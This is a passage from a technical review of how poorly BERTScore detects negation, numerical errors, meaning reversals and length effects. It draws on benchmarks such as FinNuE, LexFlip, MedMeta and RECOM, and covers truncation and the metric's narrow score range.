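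The type of sentence also matters. Kletz and colleagues point out that the studies reporting insensitivity to negation used statements of general fact. Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) instead used short texts in which the first sentence makes a particular word likely or impossible in the second. The models they tested chose the impossible word much less often, which suggests that they take negation into account.

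More recent tests of how well encoders handle negation have given mixed results. Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, trained the large version of BERT on CondaQA, a set of questions about passages with negation. It answered 46.8% of the questions correctly. CondaQA also groups questions that differ in small but decisive ways, and BERT got every question right in only 2.2% of the groups. In earlier work, the large RoBERTa model scored 54.1% and 13.6% on the same two measures. On two narrower tests of negation, however, encoders trained on matching examples scored above 99%.

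Truong and colleagues tested MPNet on NevIR, in which a search system must match each of two contrasting queries to the correct one of two documents. MPNet got both queries right 8.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. This suggests that it usually ranks the same document higher for both queries, regardless of which query contains the negation.

Much larger language models show a milder version of the problem. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that most of the models tested were nearly perfect on affirmative prompts but significantly less accurate on negated ones. It also found that adding the negation consistently shifted the probabilities in the right direction, but often not far enough to change the answer.

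All these tests measure predictions, answers or whole-sentence vectors, but BERTScore uses only the cosine similarity between token vectors. A better encoder therefore improves the score only to the extent that its response to "not" changes those similarities.

### Numbers and the FinNuE tests

Numbers are even easier to interchange than opposites, since almost any number fits in "Revenue increased by ...%". Huang and colleagues built the FinNuE dataset to test whether BERTScore distinguishes small numerical differences from large ones. They start with three sentences that put the increase at 3.56%, 4% and 40%. The first two differ by 0.44 percentage points and the last two by 36, but BERTScore gave the last two a higher similarity score (0.9764) than the first two (0.9639).

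Huang and colleagues give two reasons why different numbers get similar vectors. The first is that the encoder splits "3.56" into "3", "." and "56", so no single token represents the whole value. The second is that "4" and "40" share a digit. The second reason is doubtful, because "40" is a single token in their own breakdown of the sentence, and the encoder processes a single token as one vocabulary entry, not as separate digits. The two numbers more likely have similar vectors because they appear in similar contexts.

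The splitting also weakens the example. The sentence with 3.56% has eight tokens and the one with 4% has six, so BERTScore has to match two extra tokens. Changing 4% to 40% only replaces one token. The score may therefore reflect the decimal places as much as the size of the number, and comparing 4% with 5% and 40% would have been a cleaner test.

The score of 0.9764 gives an idea of how similar the vectors for "4" and "40" are. In a sentence of six tokens, the tokens' similarities fall short of 1 by a total of 6 × (1 − 0.9764) = 0.14. Even if the number token accounts for all of that, its similarity is still about 0.86. That is above the average of 0.76 that Burdick and colleagues found for pairs of synonyms, although they used single words and a different layer.

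FinNuE starts from 9,227 sentences taken from financial tweets, news articles and the annual reports of 55 large US-listed companies. Huang and colleagues altered one number at a time, using either random or rule-based changes. Random changes moved the number up or down, typically by up to 100%, to give nine variants. Rule-based changes were specific edits, such as 3.5 to 3.56, 1,000 to 10,000, or a date to the same day in another year. The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to check whether the variants were plausible and dropped sets with too many implausible ones, leaving 14,651 sets of random variants and 23,730 sets of rule-based ones.

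Three tests check whether BERTScore reflects numerical distance, using sets of sentence variants with different numbers. In the triplet test, the variant with the closest number must score higher than the one with the most distant number. The listwise test uses Kendall's τ to compare the ranking of all variants by BERTScore with their ranking by numerical distance. The cross-pair test takes two different sentences, each paired with one of its variants, and the pair with the smaller numerical change must score higher. The tests use two encoders, the standard BERT model and FinBERT, a version trained further on financial documents.

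| Test | Guessing | BERT, random changes | BERT, rule-based changes | FinBERT, random changes | FinBERT, rule-based changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triplet (accuracy) | 50% | 92.1% | 83.1% | 91.9% | 84.3% |
| Listwise (Kendall's τ) | 0 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Cross-pair (accuracy) | 50% | 67.3% | 48.2% | 67.7% | 48.6% |

Training FinBERT on far more text about revenues and margins made almost no difference, because "revenue rose 2%" and "revenue rose 20%" are both normal sentences in that text too.

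Within one sentence, a bigger numerical error usually gets a lower BERTScore, so the triplet results don't support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that BERTScore "largely ignores numerical magnitude". If the score ignored magnitude, it would be right about half the time, but it was right in 83% to 92% of cases. The listwise results also show some sensitivity. Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.54 means that about 77% of pairs of variants were in the right order, and 0.34 means about 67%. Some of this sensitivity may come from the way the numbers are written, because a much larger number often has more digits and splits into different tokens.

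The claim of "near-complete failure" is based on the cross-pair test, which is harder to interpret. FinNuE measures numerical distance as the plain difference between two figures, so a change from $2 to $3 counts as 1 and a change from $1,000 to $1,010 counts as 10. The test therefore requires a higher similarity for the first pair, although the first price rose by 50% and the second by 1%. A metric that perfectly tracked relative change would fail this comparison. Sentence length also interferes, because the same edit lowers similarity less in a longer sentence.

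The distance also ignores units, so "15%" and "15M" both count as 15. This matters for rule-based changes that alter the unit. One such change turns "1 week" into "7 days" or "1 month". The distance from "1 week" is 6 for "7 days" and 0 for "1 month", so a metric would be penalised for correctly rating "7 days" as the closer match. Another change rewrites "110 million" as "0.11 billion", which is the same amount but counts as a difference of almost 110. Such cases may explain part of the gap between the random and rule-based results.

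The cross-pair results show that the relationship between a drop in BERTScore and the size of a numerical error varies from sentence to sentence. Anyone who applies a single cut-off to many different answers relies on that relationship staying the same.

For checking facts, though, how the wrong numbers rank matters less than whether they all score below the right one. If revenue rose by 2%, then 3% and 20% are both false. FinNuE doesn't compare wrong numbers with correct ones written in a different form, such as "two percent", and in that case the wrong number could well score higher. Burdick and colleagues measured a similarity of just 0.53 between "79.0" and "seventy-nine".

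## Tests with statements changed to say the opposite

Several studies take a true statement, make a meaning-reversing edit and measure how far BERTScore falls. A complete test would score four texts against the same reference:

- the reference itself, which scores 1
- a copy that says the opposite, for instance because of an added or deleted "not"
- a faithful paraphrase
- an unrelated text

To be useful for fact-checking, BERTScore has to score a paraphrase of a statement higher than a copy changed to say the opposite. Scores for identical and unrelated texts show how much of the scale BERTScore uses in practice. Most of the studies leave out at least one of these four comparisons.

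### The share of the working range

The size of a drop in BERTScore is hard to interpret without knowing the range of scores the metric gives in practice. Leung, Wein and Schneider (2022), in *Semantic Similarity as a Window into Vector- and Graph-Based Metrics*, compared BERTScore with human similarity ratings for pairs of short English texts. BERTScore averaged 0.89 on the 198 pairs that people judged completely dissimilar. If 0.89 is treated as the bottom of the scale, a drop of 0.02 is 18% of the range between 0.89 and 1.

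Baseline rescaling also changes the size of a drop. With a baseline of 0.83, for example, a raw drop of 0.02 becomes 0.12.

Baral (2026), in *LEXFLIP*, gets around both problems by dividing the drop by the metric's own range:

$$\text{share} = \frac{m(s,s)-m(s,s')}{m(s,s)-m(s,u)}$$

Here $m$ is the metric, $s$ the original sentence, $s'$ the reversed copy and $u$ an unrelated sentence. The share is 0 if the reversed copy scores as high as the original, and 1 if it scores as low as the unrelated sentence. Rescaling doesn't affect the share, because subtracting the scores removes the baseline and dividing the differences removes the scaling factor.

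An unrelated text with similar vocabulary scores higher, which narrows the range and raises the share. In the data that Leung and colleagues used, an average of 57% of the tokens in one text also occurred in the other. This overlap helps explain why "What is the difference between a stock and a bond?" scored 0.94 against the same question about a mode and a scale.

### French laws with one small change

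Baral designed the LexFlip test set for metrics that check whether a simplified legal text still means the same. Researchers had been testing whether such metrics give identical sentences the top score and unrelated sentences the bottom score. In *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a study of legal meaning, BERTScore passed the test with identical sentences, but no metric fully passed the one with unrelated sentences. Baral objects that wording and meaning change together between those two extremes, so even a count of shared words would do well. LexFlip changes the legal effect while keeping the wording almost constant.

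The sentences come from two Quebec statutes, one on car insurance and one on road safety. Each gets one edit from a fixed set of rules, including these:

- "doit" (must) becomes "peut" (may), or the reverse
- "ne ... pas" (not) disappears
- "avant" (before) becomes "après" (after), or the reverse
- an amount grows tenfold
- "tous les" (all) becomes "certains" (some)
- the insurer and the insured change places

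A filter removed edits that made the French ungrammatical, which left 373 pairs. On average, 93% of the distinct words in a pair occur in both versions. The unrelated sentences come from the same statutes.

Baral rescaled each metric's scores to run from 0 to 1 across the whole test. With CamemBERTv2, a French encoder, BERTScore averaged 1.000 for identical sentences, 0.982 for sentences changed to say the opposite and 0.193 for unrelated ones. The drop for opposite sentences was therefore 2.2% of the drop for unrelated ones, since (1.000 − 0.982) / (1.000 − 0.193) = 0.022.

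| Method | Identical | Reversed | Unrelated | Share of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore F1, CamemBERTv2 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 |
| BERTScore recall, CamemBERTv2 | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.240 | 0.023 |
| BERTScore, FlauBERT | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.393 | 0.035 |
| Four models with one vector per sentence | 1.000 | 0.972–0.983 | 0.266–0.316 | 0.024–0.039 |
| Word overlap | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
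| LLM judge | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 |
| NLI in both directions | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 |

Changing "must" to "may" lowers a plain word-overlap score more than it lowers BERTScore, because word overlap counts the two words as a complete mismatch, while BERTScore gives partial credit for their similarity.

BERTScore's low share is largely due to averaging. If swapping one word leaves an overlap of 93%, the sentence has about 28 distinct words. If the new word matched the old one only as well as words in unrelated sentences match each other, the score would fall by 1/28 of the distance to the score for unrelated sentences, a share of 0.036. BERTScore's actual shares, 0.022 to 0.035, aren't far below that.

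BERTScore ranked the identical sentence above the one with the opposite meaning in every pair. This test is easy because almost any change to an exact copy lowers the score.

The NLI method uses a classifier to estimate the probability that the original sentence entails the edited one, and vice versa, then keeps the lower value. Checking both directions matters because "must" normally implies "may", but not the reverse. Using either direction alone gave a share of only 0.42 to 0.47.

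The NLI classifier also underrated identical sentences, giving an average probability of only 0.78 that a sentence entails itself. The probability reached 0.99 for just 1.3% of sentences, so a strict cut-off would reject many exact copies. In 6.7% of pairs, NLI failed to rank the identical sentence above the reversed one. Baral adds that edits involving negation, "all" and "some", or opposites resemble the examples in NLI training data, so the 0.670 may partly reflect training on similar edits.

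The LLM judge, a DeepSeek chat model, gave reversed sentences an average of 6.69 out of 10. It was instructed to deduct one point per legal error, and a reversal can count as a single error. When Baral replaced these instructions with a bare one, the share rose to 0.687. The judge also scored reversals unevenly, giving 4.72 points when "may" replaced "must" but 8.02 when "must" replaced "may".

The results for each kind of edit are averages over all 13 scoring methods, including NLI and the judge, so they don't show how BERTScore alone performed. Deleting "ne ... pas" had the largest average share, at 0.333. Swapping insurer and insured had the smallest, at 0.035, although it changes who owes what to whom.

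Baral also compared the metrics with law students' ratings of simplified insurance clauses. The difference in length between the original and simplified clauses correlated with the ratings at 0.64, compared with 0.29 and 0.48 for BERTScore with the two encoders. But the length difference had a share of only 0.011 on LexFlip.

LexFlip shows that reversing a statement's meaning lowers BERTScore by only a small part of the metric's range. As Baral acknowledges, it has no paraphrases, so it doesn't show whether a correct rewording would lower the score more.

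### Medical conclusions from negated evidence

Language models write the false statements in *MedMeta*, unlike in LexFlip, where a rule makes the error. For the negated condition, a language model first reversed the findings in the abstracts of the underlying studies but kept the study designs the same. The benchmark covers 81 meta-analyses and compares each model-written conclusion with the published one, using BERTScore and a panel of three LLM judges that score from 0 to 5.

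| Model | BERTScore, correct evidence | BERTScore, negated evidence | Judges, correct evidence | Judges, negated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 0.855 | 0.845 | 3.16 | 1.01 |
| o4-mini | 0.835 | 0.840 | 2.79 | 1.19 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.840 | 0.843 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.840 | 0.840 | 2.58 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.840 | 0.845 | 2.72 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 0.840 | 0.845 | 2.56 | 1.00 |
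| Qwen3 8B, DeepSeek version | 0.840 | 0.842 | 2.55 | 1.17 |

For five of the seven models, BERTScore was slightly higher with the negated evidence. All the differences were within the standard error of about 0.01. The judges' scores fell by more than half for every model.

The judges' averages don't reveal how many conclusions were actually reversed. In the scoring guide, 0 means "contradictory" and 1 means "substantially different", so an average near 1 doesn't imply that every conclusion said the opposite. The published margins of error do narrow it down, assuming they reflect the spread across the 81 conclusions. For Gemini Flash 2.5, the margin of ±0.19 implies a standard deviation of about 0.87. With that mean and spread:

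- At most 16% of the conclusions can have averaged 3 or more, the lowest grade for getting the main findings right.
- At least 14% must have averaged below 1, which requires a 0 from at least one judge.
- At most 43% can have received a 0 from all three judges.

Most of the conclusions were therefore seriously wrong, but probably fewer than half were clear reversals. These estimates also depend on the judges' scores being accurate. The scores correlated at 0.65 to 0.81 with those of people with medical or biological training, but that check didn't include the negated condition.

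BERTScore changed just as little in a comparison without any negation. When the models reasoned from memory, their conclusions scored 0.830 to 0.850, almost the same as with the abstracts. The judges gave these conclusions between 1.77 and 2.90 points, and every model scored lower than it had with the correct abstracts. BERTScore therefore seems to miss differences in the quality of these conclusions in general, not just reversals.

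### Answers ordered by correctness

Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, include paraphrases, which LexFlip lacks. They sort answers to open questions into eight classes. An exact copy of the reference, a paraphrase and a different but correct answer share the top rank. The other five classes, from best to worst, are a correct answer with a true addition, a partial answer, a correct answer with a false addition, a wrong answer, and an answer that contradicts the reference or the question's premise.

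Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote answers for each class to questions from school to undergraduate level. People relabelled 1,638 of the answers, and their labels agreed with the intended ones at a Cohen's kappa of 0.78. The main test uses 7,827 answers and counts how often a metric gives the higher score to the answer from the better class, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

The table shows four difficult comparisons. CAP, the researchers' own metric, turns each question and answer into a statement and then applies natural language inference (NLI) in both directions.

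| Answer that should score higher | Answer that should score lower | BERTScore | BLEU | CAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Partial answer | 51.9% | 36.5% | 59.7% |
| Different correct answer | Wrong answer | 57.2% | 36.8% | 73.2% |
| Correct, with true addition | Partial answer | 32.0% | 51.4% | 16.3% |
| Correct, with true addition | Correct, with false addition | 30.9% | 34.8% | 69.5% |

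BERTScore did slightly better than guessing at telling a different correct answer from a wrong one, and it hardly separated paraphrases from partial answers. In the other two comparisons, it usually gave the higher score to the answer from the lower class.

The order in the third row is debatable, since some users prefer a short, incomplete answer to one with unrequested extras. The researchers say that others may want to adapt it. CAP does worst here because it gives most weight to whether the reference entails the answer. The reference usually entails an answer that repeats only part of it, but not one with an added fact.

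In the last row, BERTScore probably fell below 50% because the false additions were shorter or closer to the reference in wording than the true ones, not because they were false. BLEU and two other metrics that rely on matching words also scored below 50%.

Across all comparisons between classes, BERTScore was right 56.2% of the time and CAP 77.7%. BERTScore's class averages were in the wrong order for 11 of 25 pairs of classes, compared with 4 for CAP. CAP had some advantage, because Yotkova and colleagues chose its settings using 1,000 other answers from the same benchmark. They don't report BERTScore's results for contradictory answers separately, so the study doesn't show how often a contradiction outscored a paraphrase.

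### Earlier tests in English

Koch, Aßenmacher and Heumann (2022), in *Pre-trained language models evaluating themselves*, automatically negated sentences in 2,000 English news texts and scored the altered texts against the originals. BERTScore and several other metrics, including BLEU, averaged between 0.81 and 0.86, although the researchers had expected a sharp drop. Two metrics trained for evaluation scored lower. BLEURT averaged 0.77, and NUBIA, which includes a natural language inference model, averaged 0.65.

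These BERTScores are rescaled so that random pairs of texts score about 0 and identical texts score 1. Negation lowered the score by 14% to 19% of that range, several times as much as the edits in LexFlip. One possible reason is the encoder, a large DeBERTa model with extra training in natural language inference. The texts and edits also differed, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the encoder's effect.

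The automatic negation was often incomplete. In the paper's example, "He's quick, he's a very complete player and in great form" becomes "He's quick, he's not a very complete player and in great form". The player is still described as quick and in great form, so a fairly high score isn't absurd. Koch and colleagues also note that they had no human ratings to show how low the scores should have been.

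In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) damaged human-written summaries and translations in many ways, step by step. A metric passed a test if its average score kept falling as the damage increased. BERTScore passed the negation test, which shows only that its average score fell as more sentences were negated. The study compared the damaged texts only with their undamaged versions, not with correct texts that were worded differently.

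The same researchers also searched for changes that BERTScore would miss. Their program deleted or replaced one token at a time, always choosing the change that kept BERTScore highest. Changing "seven" coworkers to "eight" in one sentence raised the score by 0.28%, and changing "He" to "They" in another raised it by 0.17%. An edited copy can't outscore an exact one, so the increase for "eight" must come from a comparison with a separately worded translation. When the researchers turned such patterns into general rules and applied them to the whole dataset, the effect did not generalize. A wrong number can therefore raise the score, but these examples don't show that it usually does.

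Hanna and Bojar found that faulty translations often outscored correct ones when they shared the reference's wording. Their data also give a rough estimate of how much rewording lowers the score. Two correct translations of the same sentence had an average rescaled score of 0.587, about 0.41 below the maximum of 1. In their data from English learners, sentences with five errors left in scored 0.812 against another annotator's corrected version, a drop of about 0.19. The two figures come from different texts, and most of the learners' errors were grammatical. Even so, the drop from a correct rewording was more than twice the largest drop from negation in the news texts.

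### Differences between the tests

Changing the encoder can raise the share without making BERTScore much better at detecting reversals. In LexFlip, the share rises from 0.022 with CamemBERTv2 to 0.035 with FlauBERT, but the drop itself grows only from 0.018 to 0.021. Most of the increase in the share comes from FlauBERT's higher scores for unrelated sentences, which narrow the range.

Newer embedding models also have trouble with negation, at least in document search. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) tested whether search systems rank an original document above a version edited to support the negated claim. When the edit changed less than 2% of the text, BM25, a keyword method, ranked the original higher in about 84% of cases. Two embedding models, from Qwen3 and Jina, did so in close to 50% of cases, regardless of the size of the edit. These percentages don't apply to BERTScore, because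 it compares two full texts token by token rather than searching with a short query.

The French and English studies used different encoders, so the tests can't separate the effect of language from that of the encoder. They also don't measure BERTScore's response to each kind of reversal on a common scale. The FinNuE tests of numbers and the tests of reversed sentiment don't provide one either, because their designs differed.

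### Constructed edits and real errors

There is little evidence on how often models make the kind of error used in these tests. Yotkova and colleagues had people label three models' answers to about 1,000 questions each, but all three models are much weaker than today's best.

| Label | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the reference or the question's premise | 6 | 3 | 8 |
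| Wrong in another way | 123 | 206 | 91 |
| Correct, with a false addition | 6 | 7 | 16 |

Explicit contradictions made up less than 1% of each model's answers, but the line between the first two labels is unclear. An answer of "eight" rules out a reference answer of "seven", yet an annotator might not call it an explicit contradiction. Each answer had only one annotator. The models also had instructions to answer briefly, as in an exam, and longer answers have more room for false additions.

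Reversals may be more common when a model works from faulty sources. In *MedMeta*, the models drew false conclusions from negated abstracts instead of rejecting the abstracts, and a system that retrieves misleading documents could do the same.

Models also rarely reproduce the reference with only one word changed. *MindCopilot* (2026), a study of writing with language models, gives an example in which the reference is "This improvement enables the model to scale to larger capacities" and the evaluated text is "This improvement is caused by the increase in model capacity". The evaluated text reverses cause and effect, but it also changes much of the wording. *MindCopilot* describes the BERTScore as high, though the rewording should keep it below that of a near-copy. In MedMeta, the false conclusions and the better ones both scored about 0.84, not 0.98.

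## How answer length moves the score

An answer's length changes its BERTScore even when every statement is correct, and it affects precision and recall differently. An edit that reverses a text's meaning leaves it about the same length, but real answers can be several times longer or shorter than the reference.

### Adding text to an answer

Suppose a candidate of $L$ tokens has precision $P$, and someone adds $M$ tokens whose best matches in the reference average $q$. If the vectors of the original tokens stay the same, the new precision is

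$$P' = \frac{LP + Mq}{L+M}.$$

The new precision is a weighted average of $P$, the precision of the original tokens, and $q$, the precision of the added ones. It falls if the added tokens match less well than the original ones, and rises if they match better.

BERTScore recall matches each reference token to the most similar token in the candidate. Adding text to the candidate keeps the existing options and adds new ones, so recall could not fall if the original tokens' vectors stayed the same. In practice, the added text changes the context of those tokens, which shifts their vectors and can lower recall slightly.

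Lengthening an answer raises F1 if the gain in recall outweighs any loss in precision, which is most likely when the original answer was incomplete. For example, a 10-token answer might cover only half of a 20-token reference. The answer's tokens and the 10 reference tokens it covers match at 0.95, but the other 10 reference tokens match only loosely, at 0.80. Precision is 0.95, recall is 0.875 and F1 is 0.911. (The similarities in this example and the next are illustrative.) Adding 10 tokens that match the missing half at 0.95 raises F1 to 0.95.

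If one of those added tokens is a wrong word that matches at only 0.85, F1 is still 0.945. An answer that gets a fact wrong can therefore score higher than one that leaves the fact out.

### Padding a correct answer

If a correct 10-token answer covers all of a 10-token reference, with every match at 0.95, its F1 is 0.95. If the writer then adds 30 tokens of background that the reference doesn't contain, and these match at 0.80, precision falls to (10 × 0.95 + 30 × 0.80) / 40 = 0.8375. Recall stays at 0.95, and F1 falls to 0.89.

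| Added tokens | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| 10 | 0.875 | 0.950 | 0.911 |
| 30 | 0.838 | 0.950 | 0.890 |
| 90 | 0.815 | 0.950 | 0.877 |

The first 10 extra tokens lower F1 more than the next 80 combined. F1 can't fall below 0.869 here, however many tokens the writer adds, because precision never drops below 0.80.

By comparison, a 10-token copy of the reference with one word changed to its opposite scores 0.985, assuming the new word has a similarity of 0.85 to the original and the other tokens' vectors stay the same. That is well above the padded correct answer and slightly above an exact copy of the reference with two extra tokens, which scores 0.983 if each extra token has a similarity of 0.80 to its closest match.

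True and false padding have the same effect on the score if their tokens match equally well. Suppose the reference is "Canberra is the capital of Australia". One answer adds "It was founded in 1913", which is true, and another adds "It was founded in 1931", which is false. The reference contains no date, so either year can match it only loosely, and the two answers will score almost the same. This may partly explain why BERTScore did so badly at separating true from false additions in the tests by Yotkova and colleagues.

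Weighting rare tokens more heavily changes how much padding lowers the score, but the change doesn't depend on whether the padding is true. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, a word that appears in none of the references gets the highest weight, so an unusual name in a correct explanation can lower the score more than a false statement in everyday words.

### Long sources and several references

When the reference is a long source article, F1 tends to favor longer summaries. A summary can cover only a small part of the article, so recall is low and almost any additional content from the article raises it.

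Precision alone, the usual choice for this comparison, can also rise with length if the summary copies text from the article. For example, adding 50 copied tokens that match at 0.98 to a 50-token summary with a precision of 0.90 raises its precision to 0.94, even though any false claims in the original summary remain.

The length of the article also affects the score, because each summary token takes its best match from the article. If the token vectors stay fixed, adding text to the article can raise precision but not lower it. The added text also offers more matches for false claims, such as one that swaps the buyer and the seller of a company.

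When there are several references, the official software returns the score against the closest one (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2023, documentation for *bert-score 0.3.13*). An extra reference can therefore raise the score but never lower it. This helps correct answers with unusual wording, since only one reference has to resemble them. If the references include very short texts, it also helps very short answers, which have a good chance of matching one of those texts exactly.

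### A ranking of models that follows length

*RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested how far BERTScore's ranking of language models depends on answer length. The researchers collected popular questions posted in September 2025 on r/AskReddit, a forum for open-ended questions. They told five open-weight models with 7 to 10 billion parameters to answer each question in under 50 words. After they removed every question that at least one model had declined to answer, 11,528 remained.

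The references were the replies people had posted directly under each question (median 14, mean 56). The researchers scored each answer against every reply and kept the highest score.

As a control, the replies to each question were also compared with the same model's answer to a different question. This random pairing keeps the length and style of the answers unchanged but removes the connection in content.

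The five models' average raw F1 scores ranged from 0.853 to 0.866. The random-pair floor, which is the score for an answer to the wrong question, averaged 0.843 across the models. An F1 of 0.86 was at most about 0.02 above this floor, even though it looks like close agreement.

The table lists the models from shortest to longest answers, with rescaled scores.

| Model | Mean words | Precision, right question | Precision, wrong question | F1, right question | F1, wrong question |
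|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.9 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Falcon3-10B | 15.1 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Granite3.1-Dense-8B | 32.4 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Precision appears to rank the models, and this ranking matches the order of their answer lengths. Krishnappa and colleagues measured the gaps with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. The largest gap between two models was 0.63 for precision and 0.53 for F1. Statisticians usually call gaps of this size medium.

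To remove the effect of length, the researchers then pooled all the answers, fitted one straight line to predict the score from the number of words, and compared the models on the difference between actual and predicted scores. The largest gap between models shrank to 0.09 for precision and 0.11 for F1, both negligible.

If the models with shorter answers were also better, adjusting for length would remove some of their real advantage. The control makes it unlikely that they were better, because the models rank in the same order by precision when they answer the wrong question. Qwen's answers to the wrong questions had an F1 of 0.18, almost as high as the 0.20 for Granite's answers to the right ones. Subtracting each model's F1 on the wrong questions from its F1 on the right ones leaves a difference of 0.08 to 0.09 for all five.

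Three LLM judges rated answers to 1,000 of the questions, and their ratings don't support the ranking either. The models differed negligibly in how well their answers reflected the views in the replies, with a largest gap of 0.10 to 0.16. The gaps were larger for relevance to the question, at 0.40 to 0.57, but the models with longer answers scored higher. Length may have influenced these ratings too, and the researchers had no human ratings to show which models were better.

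Length explained much less of the variation in the gap between BERTScore's scores for right and wrong questions, typically only 7% for F1 and 10% for precision. But BERTScore was not especially good at telling the two apart. The gap was about 0.8 standard deviations for precision, compared with about 2 for the cosine similarity of whole-text vectors. The whole-text method, however, gave all five models nearly the same score.

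#### Taking the best of many replies

Choosing the best reply inflates recall in particular, because a one-word reply is easy to match, even by accident. Mistral's answers to the wrong questions had an average rescaled recall of 0.002 across all replies, but 0.28 when only the best reply counted.

For a single pair of texts, F1 lies about midway between precision and recall, but Qwen's average F1 (0.866) is lower than both its precision (0.867) and its recall (0.887). The study therefore seems to have picked the best reply separately for each measure. Qwen and Falcon gave the shortest answers, and their most common F1 was exactly 1. That score normally means an answer repeated a reply word for word, which is much easier with a reply such as "World of Warcraft" than with a paragraph.

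Short answers scored higher even when scores were averaged over all replies instead of taken from the best one. Rescaled precision fell steadily as answers got longer, from 0.11 for Qwen to 0.007 for Llama.

#### What carries over to factual questions

RECOM consists mainly of opinion questions, for which a popular reply needn't be correct, so it can't show how often length makes a false answer outscore a true one. Extra tokens enter the average the same way for factual answers, but the size of the effect may differ. The five models were also similar in size, and all wrote short answers. Length might explain less of the ranking among models that differ more in quality.

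Krishnappa and colleagues recommend reporting the ratio of candidate length to reference length, and adding length-adjusted scores when it exceeds 2. That threshold seems too high. In their study, Llama's answers averaged 32.8 words and the replies 19.1, a ratio of 1.7, yet the ranking still followed length.

### Long summaries in German

*MÖVE* found that length lowers BERTScore for summaries too. Across its 39 models, summary length relative to the references had a correlation of −0.37 with BERTScore F1, but about 0 with the benchmark's claim-by-claim measure of factual correctness. Longer summaries therefore weren't generally worse by that measure, which makes it less likely that they got lower BERTScores simply because weaker models wrote them.

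Answer length explains how GPT-OSS 120B could rank 2nd on factual correctness but 29th on BERTScore, and Mistral Large 3 1st and 16th. Of the 39 models, such discrepancies occurred only among the six whose summaries averaged more than three times the length of the references.

The factual measure has its own problem with long texts. GPT-4o Mini breaks the summary and the reference into claims and checks which claims in each text the other supports. Extra claims should lower the result, but MÖVE found that GPT-4o Mini condenses a long summary into about as many claims as a short one. This discards harmless filler but could also discard false details, so a high rank on this measure doesn't prove that everything in a long summary is correct.

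In this benchmark, the language of the summaries influenced BERTScore more than their length did. Some models didn't write all their summaries in German, and the share in German correlated with BERTScore at 0.80.

### Whether BERTScore rewards long answers

Adding text to an existing answer raises its BERTScore recall, and can raise F1 when the reference is much longer than the candidate. It usually doesn't raise F1 when the references are short, as the results from RECOM and MÖVE show.

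Recall doesn't always favor the model with longer answers, because models' answers differ in more than length. In RECOM, Llama wrote the longest answers and Qwen the shortest. Llama had the highest recall when the researchers averaged over all replies, but Qwen had the highest when they used the best reply instead.

The length penalty can also make F1 look better at checking facts than it is. If wrong answers in a dataset tend to be longer than right ones, F1 will give many of them lower scores without detecting what is wrong. This advantage disappears when the wrong answers are short.

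### Text beyond the encoder's limit

The encoders BERT, RoBERTa and XLM can process at most 512 tokens, according to the official documentation, and two of those mark the start and end of the text. The software therefore cuts anything after the first 510 tokens of content in both the candidate and the reference. The documentation suggests XLNet for longer texts.

Truncation happens before the encoder calculates any vectors, so the removed text can't affect the score even through context. If a candidate and a reference share their first 510 tokens but end with opposite conclusions, BERTScore is exactly 1. Padding after that point doesn't change the score. Padding before the answer is more harmful because enough of it pushes the answer past the limit.

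References can also exceed the limit. One of MÖVE's four summarization datasets, on European Union laws, has reference summaries that average 818 tokens, counted as whole words. The benchmark uses a multilingual BERT encoder, and with the official cut, at least 38% of a reference of that length would be left out of the score. The true share would probably be higher, because BERT splits many German words into several tokens.

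The problem is greater when the reference is a source document. The ministry publications in MÖVE average 23,092 tokens, so the 510-token limit would cover about 2% of a publication of that length. MÖVE compares summaries with reference summaries instead, but if a summary were scored against the publication itself, a finding correctly reported from page 40 would be matched only against text from the opening pages.

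The length at which BERTScore cuts off text depends on the encoder and the software. In *fix(bertscore): cap model_max_length to prevent Rust tokenizer OverflowError*, a proposed correction to Hugging Face's version of the metric, xodn348 (2026) explains that the official package uses the limit declared in each encoder's settings. A large DeBERTa model, which the package's documentation recommends for the best agreement with human ratings, declares no limit. The software then substitutes an enormous number, which crashes the metric with newer libraries. The correction would set the limit to 512 tokens in such cases.

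Other implementations handle long texts differently. mbrs also cuts texts at the encoder's declared limit. For the TorchMetrics version, Lightning AI's *BERT Score* documentation lists a default maximum of 512 tokens and a separate truncation option that is off by default. The aac-metrics version for several references, documented in *aac_metrics.functional.bert_score_mrefs module*, has a default maximum of 64 tokens, or around 50 English words. A BERTScore for a long answer is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which software produced it and how much of the text it compared.

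## The narrow range of raw scores and the choice of a cut-off

To label answers right or wrong with BERTScore, an evaluator has to choose a cut-off, the lowest score that counts as right. A cut-off that looks strict can be very lenient, because raw scores are usually far above 0. With the large RoBERTa model, two unrelated English sentences score about 0.83 on average, so an answer about a different topic would usually pass a cut-off of 0.8.

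### Why unrelated sentences score above 0.8

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the narrow range of scores may come from the "learned geometry" of contextual embeddings. An encoder's vectors tend to cluster in a small range of directions, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated tokens have somewhat similar vectors. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, two random ones would be nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity close to 0.

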